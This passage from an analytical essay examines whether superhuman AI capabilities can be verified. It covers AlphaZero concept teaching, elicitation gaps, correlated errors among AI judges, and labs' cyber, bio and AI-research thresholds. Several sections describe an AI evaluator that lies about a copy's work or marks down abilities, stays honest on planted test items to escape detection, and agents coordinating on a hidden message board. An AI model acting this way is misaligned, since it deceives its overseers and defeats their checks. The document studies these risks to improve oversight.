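at every step, where z⁺ is the network's list of numbers for a position on the preferred line, z⁻ is the list for a position on a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. They favoured solutions in which most of the weights were zero. Such a v picks out something that AlphaZero's plan has more of than the alternative, and nobody needs to know what it is in order to find it.

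Many of these candidates would be familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes how the researchers filtered them. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because these positions were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late.

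They then checked whether each idea was teachable. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check for novelty, they tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce v more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

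Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving ideas. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles on each of three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same ideas. Nobody told them which idea a puzzle illustrated.

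| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, White would have been losing. The grandmasters had trouble finding such plans but could appreciate them afterwards, and one called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

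The gains are probably real, but they are less certain than the study suggests. The players improved on eight of 13 ideas, did the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes in this pattern imply at least 0.3. Even then, a gain of 0.85 would be unlikely to come from luck alone. However, no grandmaster took the second set of puzzles without the lesson, and the researchers acknowledge that players may simply have started looking for stranger moves.

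In the study, a puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. This is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero's wins show that its moves are good. But a developer could use the same procedure to teach leading lawyers the habits of a legal AI, and their scores would rise even if the habits were mistaken. So the study is good evidence that experts can learn to recognise some skill beyond their own, provided that results have already shown the skill is worth learning.

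It is less clear how far the method extends. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* mentions an argument by Collin Burns, who led the weak-to-strong experiments, that finding concepts without human labels should work on superhuman systems in general. The method requires access to a system's internal numbers, though, and Schut and colleagues tested it only on AlphaZero. They could not share AlphaZero's code or games, so outsiders can't repeat the work on the same program.

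### Missing upper bounds below human level

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on a model's capabilities, partly because models can learn from their prompts while they work. A model might fail at a whole attack but manage several of its steps, then learn the missing ones from a manual it reads during the task. An evaluator who saw only the failure, or who tested the steps separately, could not tell how close the model was to succeeding.

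Evaluators were already missing capabilities before AI surpassed human experts. They underestimated GPT-3 at arithmetic, although it was much worse than a careful schoolchild, and GPT-4 Turbo at exploiting buffer overflows, which people had long known how to do. Evaluators knew how to multiply step by step, but didn't think of getting GPT-3 to do it.

Even so, evaluators lose some protection when a system surpasses them. While people are better at a task, their own methods suggest what to ask the system to try, and missing an ability matters less. Barnett and Thiergart note that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to do a job themselves than to get a system no better than they are to do it, unless the system can do it cheaply at scale. If a system can do something that no attacker can, attackers have good reason to work hard at eliciting it, and evaluators may have to search just as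 hard.

Elicitation might also get easier. Developers now train models to reason step by step, so users no longer need the prompting trick that GPT-3's players discovered. Barnett and Thiergart think future systems may rely less on scaffolding, though they call this very uncertain. Easier elicitation would reduce errors in tests of known abilities, but evaluators would still have to think of other abilities to test.

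Once somebody finds a missed ability, however late, others can confirm it more easily than they could confirm a motive. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try the step-by-step prompt and see the answers improve, whereas an agent that misbehaves once may never do so again when others rerun the test.

### Outside testers and users

Evaluators can search without a list of capabilities to test by red-teaming, in which people try to make a system do harmful or surprising things. Red-teamers will find only what they can think of and recognise, so it matters who they are. Barnett and Thiergart want independent auditors to have the same access as the developer's staff, including fine-tuning and versions of the model without safety training. They suggest that auditors test a system first, the developer tests it next, and the auditors then review the developer's results. Auditors should go first because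 they are less likely to overlook the same things as the developer if they haven't seen its list. But Barnett and Thiergart accept that audits don't remove the basic limits of testing.

Specialists are also scarce. The AlphaZero study needed four of the world's best players to examine 13 ideas in chess alone. To examine a general model the same way, a developer would need equally good experts in virology, law, finance and dozens of other fields, and many of them would find nothing unusual.

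Ordinary users far outnumber experts. If an ability shows up once in a million uses, a team that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while users who make ten million attempts are almost certain to. This may be partly why players of a text-adventure game were ahead of academic researchers in 2020. But unlike experts, users discover abilities only after release. Those who mean harm have reason to keep quiet about what they find, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it.

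*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, which treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The company commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. This is sensible, but it depends on somebody finding the technique and telling others about it.

### Models that propose tests

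AI systems can also suggest what to test. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o write tasks for itself. In each round, the model saw some of the existing tasks, proposed a new type of task, and wrote code to run and score it. A filter discarded proposals too similar to earlier ones. After 5,000 rounds, 1,330 tasks remained, at a cost of about ten cents each. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar system, whose prompt includes the promise of a reward for uncovering surprising abilities or failures.

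The tasks ranged from code and legal texts to puzzles. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. These results came about nine months after OpenAI released the model. About 20% of new proposals were still passing the filter at the end, so the search was far from finished. Even if the rate had fallen to zero, it might only have meant that GPT-4o could no longer generate new tasks.

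Lu and colleagues also asked people recruited online to check the tasks. These reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scores, although the scoring was slightly too generous. Agreement was lower on the tasks they rated very difficult. The reviewers weren't specialists, so when they disagreed with the scores on a hard task, it isn't clear which was right.

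One answer that Lu and colleagues present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning looks wrong. The task describes a solid whose side view is a rectangle with a triangle on top, and GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid. A square pyramid has no rectangle in its side view, so the solid is presumably a block with a pyramid on top. The researchers credited the system with an ability it hadn't shown, which is the opposite of the error with GPT-3.

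A system that proposes its own tests could also leave out tests for an ability it was hiding. Having another developer's model propose the tests would reduce this risk, but that model might not think to test for the ability.

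## Whether AI evaluators can vouch for stronger AI systems

Besides proposing tests, models can grade them, and developers already use models to check more work than people have time to read. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. A person could understand any one of those records. But when a system is better than the experts, people lack both the time and the skill to check its work, so it is unclear why they should believe the AI evaluator.

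### The circularity charge

Suppose a developer thinks its legal AI is better than any lawyer, and an AI evaluator rates the system's briefs as excellent. The rating is evidence only if the evaluator can tell excellent briefs from briefs that merely look excellent. No lawyer can confirm that the ratings are correct, so the developer has to assume that the evaluator is a good judge of superhuman legal work. That assumption is also a claim about a capability beyond human experts, and it is as hard to verify as the original claim. Using a second AI evaluator to vouch for the first would require the same assumption about the second.

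The objection holds even if judging a brief is easier than writing one, as Christiano and Leike would expect. An evaluator might well be able to judge work that it couldn't produce, but somebody still has to show that it can judge that work.

An evaluator could give a wrong verdict because it lacks the skill, makes the same mistakes as the system it is judging, or has aims that a false verdict would serve. The first two problems are matters of capability, and tests with known answers give some evidence about both. But if the evaluator might be lying, the developer has to verify its motives in order to verify the other system's capability. Capability is then no longer easier to verify than motives for any ability whose verification depends on the evaluator's verdict.

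### Judges that can't keep up

Marking mathematics with an answer key should be one of the easiest jobs for an AI evaluator, which only has to decide whether two answers are the same. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, and had five leading models answer 4,181 of them. They then had the answers marked by GPT-5 mini and by Omni-Judge, a cheap model that the makers of Omni-MATH had trained for the purpose.

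The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. Excluding cases where the problem or the answer key was flawed, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one problem, the key gave the answer as the sum, for i from 1 to n, of the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1. GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. With n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounds up to 7. The two expressions are equal for every n, but Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it looked different from the key.

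These errors changed the ranking, moving Gemini 3 Pro into first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge. The gap between the judges also grew with difficulty. For one model, it rose from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12 on the hardest.

GPT-5 mini was a much better judge, but it relied too heavily on the answer key. One problem asked for all pairs of whole numbers meeting a certain condition, and the key listed four pairs but missed (9, 2). GPT-5 correctly gave a more general answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong, as its instructions required. It also marked GPT-5 wrong all 28 times GPT-5 correctly pointed out that a problem was missing a picture.

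Ballon and colleagues studied only two judges, and a newer one would probably do better. But the researchers knew which judge to believe because mathematicians could settle the disagreements. The mathematicians had help from several AI models on the equation above, and they could follow the algebra themselves. If no human could follow the work, a developer whose two judges disagreed would not know which to keep.

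Judging is harder without an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly. A perfect system would score only 80%, because it matches the judge only on those questions. Now suppose a weaker system answers 60% correctly, misses every question the judge misses, and gives the judge's wrong answer on 60% of those. It would score 72%, with 60 points from correct answers and 12 from shared mistakes. The two scores would differ by eight points, although the true gap is 40.

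### Two checkers that make the same mistake

Developers often hope that several evaluators together will catch what one misses. Suppose a system's work contains 1,000 errors, and each of two checkers misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 1%, or ten errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, 100 get through, and the second checker has added nothing. In between, with a correlation of r between their misses, the share that both miss is

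0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9.

With r at 0.5, this is 5.5%, halfway between the result for one checker and the result for two independent ones.

AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

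Random picking is a generous baseline, because question writers choose wrong options that will tempt test-takers. Errors in the answer key also inflate the figures. If the key is wrong on three questions in a hundred, two perfect models will give the same answers to those three and be marked wrong, so they will seem to have identical blind spots when they have none. As on FrontierMath, key errors matter most for the best models, so they could explain part of why accurate models seem more alike. They are unlikely to explain the agreement between mediocre models, because most of those models' errors are real mistakes.

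Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Two independent models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree about 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

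Goel and colleagues then had nine models, without an answer key, judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the link remained after controlling for the models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

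Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and leading models have improved greatly since. If the trend has continued, it is a problem for anyone who wants to use one leading model to check another. An evaluator could look for the least similar judge available, but measuring similarity this way requires knowing how accurate each model is. On questions that nobody can answer, the evaluator can't tell whether two models agree because both are right or because they share a mistake.

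### Machine-approved answers to open questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and elsewhere, used an AI evaluator to screen leading models' answers to 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The questions, chosen from about three million, covered subjects from mathematics to science fiction.

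The evaluator checked each answer in stages. A model first guessed the question from the answer alone and compared its guess with the real question, then looked for errors of fact and logic, and then judged whether the answer was correct and complete. An answer had to pass each stage three times to go on to the next.

Nie and colleagues first tested AI evaluators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, without showing them the answer key. Only 13% of the answers were correct according to the key.

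| Evaluator | Verdicts that were right | Approved answers that were right | Right answers it approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, simple prompt | 58% | 21% | 78% |
| o3, staged checks | 82% | 31% | 34% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, staged checks, both must approve | 85% | 40% | 25% |
| Rejecting every answer | 87% | None approved | 0% |

The first column is a poor guide because a useless evaluator that rejects everything would beat all the others on it, as the simple arithmetic in the last row shows. The approvals are more informative, since an answer that both models approved was about three times as likely to be right as an average one. Most approved answers were still wrong according to the exam's answer key, but some of those may have been right, because the key contains many errors. Having o3 run the checks five times instead of three lowered both its precision and the share of right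 answers it found.

The staged evaluator approved answers to 144 of the open questions. Experts and the people who had asked the questions were able to check 91 of these and found ten correct. The models had often cited references that don't exist, and the evaluator had missed this.

On the exam, 31% of the answers the evaluator approved were right, compared with 11% on the open questions. The evaluator may have been just as skilled on the open questions. Its exam results imply that it approved about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 3. If it had the same skill on the open questions, but only 4% of the models' answers to them were right, then 11% of the answers it approved would be right. Nobody knows the true share of right answers, because nobody has checked the ones it rejected.

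An evaluator's approval is less trustworthy on harder questions, even when its skill stays the same, because fewer of the answers it judges are right. If 4% of answers are right, the evaluator would have to be 216 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one for 90% of its approvals to be right.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI "leads": it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and hadn't reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's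 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

A lack of skill in the rater is probably the smallest worry, since a person could rate the same records. By rating a random sample of 400 tasks, people could estimate, to within about four percentage points, the share that Claude leads. Bias is a bigger worry, because the rater and the worker are versions of the same model, and agents may have written some of the records. But a steady bias towards Claude would raise the figure for every month, so it couldn't explain most of the rise since February.

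The index also measures how much work Claude does, not the quality of that work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for their papers but still produced research that deserved rejection.

Outsiders have checked related claims more closely than the index. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a survey about model use. METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get, so asking the staff instead of the model is not an easy fix.

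METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers, at the company's invitation. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main estimate, published in November, that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate measures speed, so it doesn't confirm the 26%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check but said the details could help competitors go faster. The public therefore has to trust METR. That is still better than trusting Claude, because METR is a group of people with a track record and no stake in Claude's mistakes.

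Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want third parties as well as companies to track this kind of automation. Among other measures, they propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, which an accountant could check without relying on any model.

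### An evaluator with aims of its own

Mistakes that a judge shares with a sibling model are enough to produce the favouritism that Goel and colleagues measured, so the marks alone don't show whether the judge is loyal to it. But an evaluator could also give false verdicts on purpose, for example by passing dangerous work by a copy of itself, or by marking down an ability so that a system seems to be below a capability threshold. Cooperation between models is a plausible worry, since OpenAI's agents coordinated on a hidden message board for some time before the company understood what they were doing.

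People can test whether an AI evaluator lies about faulty work by planting work whose faults they already know. Suppose an evaluator lies about 5% of the faulty work it sees, and people secretly add 100 faulty pieces to its queue. The chance that it lies about at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Honest mistakes would look the same as lies, but either way the developer would learn that it can't rely on the evaluator's verdicts.

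The test works only if the evaluator can't distinguish the planted work from the rest. This is easiest to ensure when the system being judged is no better than people. Once the system is much better, the pieces that people understand well enough to plant will be the easy ones. An evaluator with something to hide could be honest about those and lie about the hard ones, where it can expect not to be caught. Its record would then be the same as an honest evaluator's.

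A developer could use an older, weaker model as the evaluator, one it considers too limited to scheme. That reduces the worry about motives, but the model may lack the skill to evaluate the stronger system, as with Omni-Judge. A leading model from a rival company may have both the skill and different aims, though based on Goel and colleagues' results, it will probably share some of the system's mistakes.

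### Answers the evaluator can't see

The usual way to avoid this circularity is to test the evaluator on problems whose answers people know but the evaluator doesn't have, as Nie and colleagues did with the exam. This directly measures how often it approves right and wrong answers at that level of difficulty. Nie and colleagues' evaluators did about as well on 30 answered Stack Exchange questions as on the exam, which is some evidence that the skill carries over to another source of questions.

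An AI evaluator's accuracy on problems with known answers is weaker evidence of its accuracy on harder problems than on similar ones. A developer could calibrate the evaluator at several levels of difficulty and look at the trend. If the evaluator approved 5% of wrong answers at each of four levels, the developer could reasonably expect a similar rate just above the fourth. If the rates were 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, the developer should expect a higher one. Either way, the developer would be extrapolating, and a superhuman system's wrong answers may be harder to spot than any in the calibration set because a better system produced them.

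The developer can also keep the evaluator's verdicts on unsolved problems and score them once the problems are solved. This removes some of the guesswork, but only for problems that people or proof checkers eventually settle, and by then the developer may be using a different evaluator.

### Reasons that anyone can check

A developer can instead ask for evidence that settles the matter without the evaluator's opinion, such as a formal proof or an input that makes a program fail. Critiques and debate help judges most when they produce this sort of evidence. People could confirm the flags in the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath because each one pointed to a particular problem. Nie and colleagues suggest proof assistants such as Lean as stronger checkers for the fields that can use them. Even a search of a library catalogue would have helped with their open questions, since it can show that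 a cited paper doesn't exist.

Once the evidence passes the check, the evaluator's skill and motives don't matter. The check also doesn't become less reliable as problems get harder. For example, Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as reliably as a proof about even numbers. However, this approach can't be used for work that produces no checkable evidence, which includes most legal strategy and research planning. And if only the easier parts of a task produce such evidence, a developer may end up with proof that those parts are right but only an opinion about the rest.

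### Contradictions

People can sometimes catch an evaluator's mistakes without knowing the right answers. Goel and colleagues recommend pairing AI evaluators with formal checks such as those in *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks* (2024), by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr. These checks look for answers that can't all be right. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone who knows nothing about the bill can tell that at least one of these is off by ten points or more, because the two should add up to 100%.

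A developer could run a similar test on an AI evaluator that compares pairs of legal briefs. Goel and colleagues mention earlier findings that AI judges favour answers in certain positions, so the developer could show the evaluator each pair in both orders. Assuming that one brief in each pair really is better, an evaluator that changes its choice on 20% of the pairs must be wrong in one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs, which makes at least 10% of all its verdicts wrong. An evaluator that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would also have made a mistake. The staged evaluator in UQ used a related check when it guessed the question from the answer, but that shows only that an answer addresses its question.

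Unlike calibration, these tests apply at any level of difficulty, because the rules of probability and logic are the same for superhuman work. But they only show the minimum number of errors an evaluator makes. An evaluator can give wrong verdicts without contradicting itself if it always prefers the longer brief, shares a false belief with the system it is judging, or lies carefully. A developer could also train an evaluator to stop contradicting itself without correcting the mistakes that the contradictions revealed.

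## Whether dangerous thresholds arrive while experts can still judge

Developers can't yet rely on AI evaluators to judge superhuman work, but they may face the most important decisions before they need to. On a fourth view, the verification advantage fades as systems surpass their judges but lasts long enough for those decisions, because developers base their capability thresholds on kinds of harm that people already understand. For example, a threshold might concern whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Specialists know what that work involves, so they can tell whether the model's help is any good. The model also crosses the threshold by bringing the novice only part of the way to an expert's skill, which it will probably do before it surpasses the experts. Its developer will therefore already have had to strengthen the safeguards by the time nobody can judge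 the model.

Whether experts can still judge models when they reach dangerous thresholds depends on where those thresholds lie and how developers decide that a model has reached one. The definitions and findings below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its system card for the same model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. They also come from two works that quote Anthropic's later documents, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

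| Area | Threshold | Finding in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | OpenAI's Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Astra meets it |
| Cyber | Anthropic's Tier 2: runs whole operations alone, with new attack methods and adaptive persistence | Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet it |
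| Biology | OpenAI's High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | OpenAI treats Astra as meeting it |
| Biology | Anthropic's CB-1: concerns making weapons that are not novel | Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as meeting it |
| Biology | OpenAI's Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle alone | Astra doesn't meet it |
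| Biology | Anthropic's CB-2: concerns making novel weapons | Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 don't meet it |
| AI research | Anthropic's: AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | Met, on the strength of expected future models |

The thresholds for known weapons fit the argument best. The others concern things that few or no people can do, such as designing a new weapon, so expecting sound judgments about them requires some other reason.

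### Attacks that work or fail

In cybersecurity, evaluators can check whether an attack succeeded without judging the quality of the model's plan. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. But the simulated company had no staff defending it, so the result is a lower bound on skill against weak defences and little evidence of skill against strong ones.

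On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. The evaluations behind this were only a few days old, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It broke the operating system within 12 hours, using previously unknown flaws.

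The outcome of each attack showed whether it worked, but experts still had to interpret it. Only someone who knew the browser could notice the missing protections. The definition also requires success against "many" hardened systems, so someone had to decide that the evidence was enough. In outside testing by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, which needs only a lower bound on capability.

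Anthropic reached the opposite verdict on a model that is also very good at finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, versus 81.3% for Opus 5.5. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic still places the model below its Tier 2, which requires complete operations as well as good exploits. Both companies may be right by their own definitions. But Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, and a threshold that doesn't specify such a result rests on expert opinion, however many outcome checks feed into it.

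The first real attack also came before the first Critical rating. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were not running on Astra, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. The harm to the company was real, though far smaller than the catastrophes these thresholds are meant to prevent.

### Known weapons and new ones

For known biological threats, OpenAI compares a model with experts on questions about laboratory work that goes wrong. It usually sets the pass mark at the 80th percentile of expert scores. On a virology test, 36 specialists averaged 22%, the pass mark was 31%, and Astra scored 56%. On questions about errors in published protocols, the pass mark was 54% and Astra scored 41%.

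In a third test, the result depended on how refusals were scored. The pass mark was 80%, and Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63%. It refused another 16, because OpenAI had trained it to refuse questions on some dangerous topics. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underrating the model, which raises the score to 90%. If Astra had answered the refused questions as accurately as the others, it would have scored about 86%, so the conclusion that it passed is probably right.

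Astra passed three of the four tests under this rule, and OpenAI treats it as High. OpenAI calls this a precaution that laboratory studies might later overturn. The classification therefore means only that OpenAI could not rule the level out, since a model that answers questions well may still not help a beginner do laboratory work.

Hong and co-authors tested that directly in a study published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (roughly five people). The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could be due to chance.

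The trial measured outcomes, so nobody had to judge the quality of the AI's advice. But with about 76 people in each group and so few finishing, AI would have had to more than triple the completion rate, to about 22%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of novices' chances of finishing. It also used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared.

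New weapons are harder to test because the decisive experiment would be to build one. OpenAI instead uses safer substitutes that can still be checked against experimental results. For one test, a company supplied unpublished measurements of how 411 small changes affect a human protein. The model is given about half of the measurements and predicts the rest. Astra scored 0.40 out of a possible 1, below the pass mark of 0.60. It also fell short on three other tests of this kind, so OpenAI concluded that it had not reached the Critical threshold.

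Whether a prediction is correct doesn't depend on expert opinion, but OpenAI chose the pass marks for its three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Nobody has measured how well someone must predict protein changes to design a pathogen. OpenAI calls the pass marks preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It has also retired two older tests. One scored DNA designs against another model's predictions, and OpenAI expected that it would become hard to tell real improvement from imitation of that model's mistakes. In the other, a label in the test environment revealed that only one of five candidates was correct.

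Anthropic relies more on expert graders. For Mythos 5.2, it gave specialists 16 hours to complete a demanding task, such as one involving phages, with the model's help. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

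Expert opinion thus decided the CB-2 finding. Specialists might also judge a truly new design infeasible, as grandmasters once thought a strong chess engine's best moves were wrong. But here others can check the graders' complaints. Anyone who knows the literature can see whether an idea is a small variation on an old one, so the finding seems sound for now. Mowshowitz agrees with it, though he doubts this method will detect when a model overcomes these faults. The judgment is getting harder, since in June Anthropic had already called it much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

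### A doubling that shows up late

Anthropic's threshold for AI research doesn't require anyone to judge a particular piece of research. If AI is doubling the pace of progress, the company's models should improve twice as fast, and so should their benchmark scores. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and did not cross the threshold. In September, it reported no sustained doubling due to AI. On 9 November, it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first concerns one model and the second concerns the progress Anthropic expects.

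METR had published its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up a few days earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the benchmark figure behind it. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of this speed-up to AI. If the causes simply add together, AI accounts for between 0.45 and 0.9 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the earlier rate. At the central estimate, AI therefore falls short of doubling the pace, but in the upper part of the range its effect would exceed a doubling.

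In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold "has already been crossed", as far as she could tell from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

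Informed people couldn't agree whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, even though nobody had to judge superhuman work. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat reprints Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's view that AI is speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

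Staff estimates don't settle it either. People using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. If they were right and AI sped up only part of the work, that part would have to be about half to produce an overall speed-up of 1.9 times (0.48 + 0.52/12 ≈ 1/1.9). The other half would then keep the overall speed-up from going much above two, however good the AI became. METR saw no sign of such a bottleneck, so the staff probably overestimated their gains, or the gains were too recent to show in the scores.

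The scores can measure a doubling only after it has happened. As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose a company's models gain 1.25 points a month on some index until AI doubles this to 2.5. Suppose also that each model's score strays from the trend by about 2.5 points and that a new model arrives every two months. When the company fits a straight line to n models, the error in its slope, in points a month, is about

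2.5 / (2 × √(n(n² − 1)/12)).

With four models, covering six months, the error is 0.56. The change of 1.25 is a little over twice that, which is just enough to detect. To tell a doubling from a speed-up of 1.8 times, the company must detect a difference of 0.25 points a month, which takes 11 models, or 20 months. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Its threshold applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration, so it could act on a forecast. The determination therefore rested on what the company expected from models it had not yet finished, rather than on outcomes or experts' opinion of the AI's work.

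### Strong skills and weak ones

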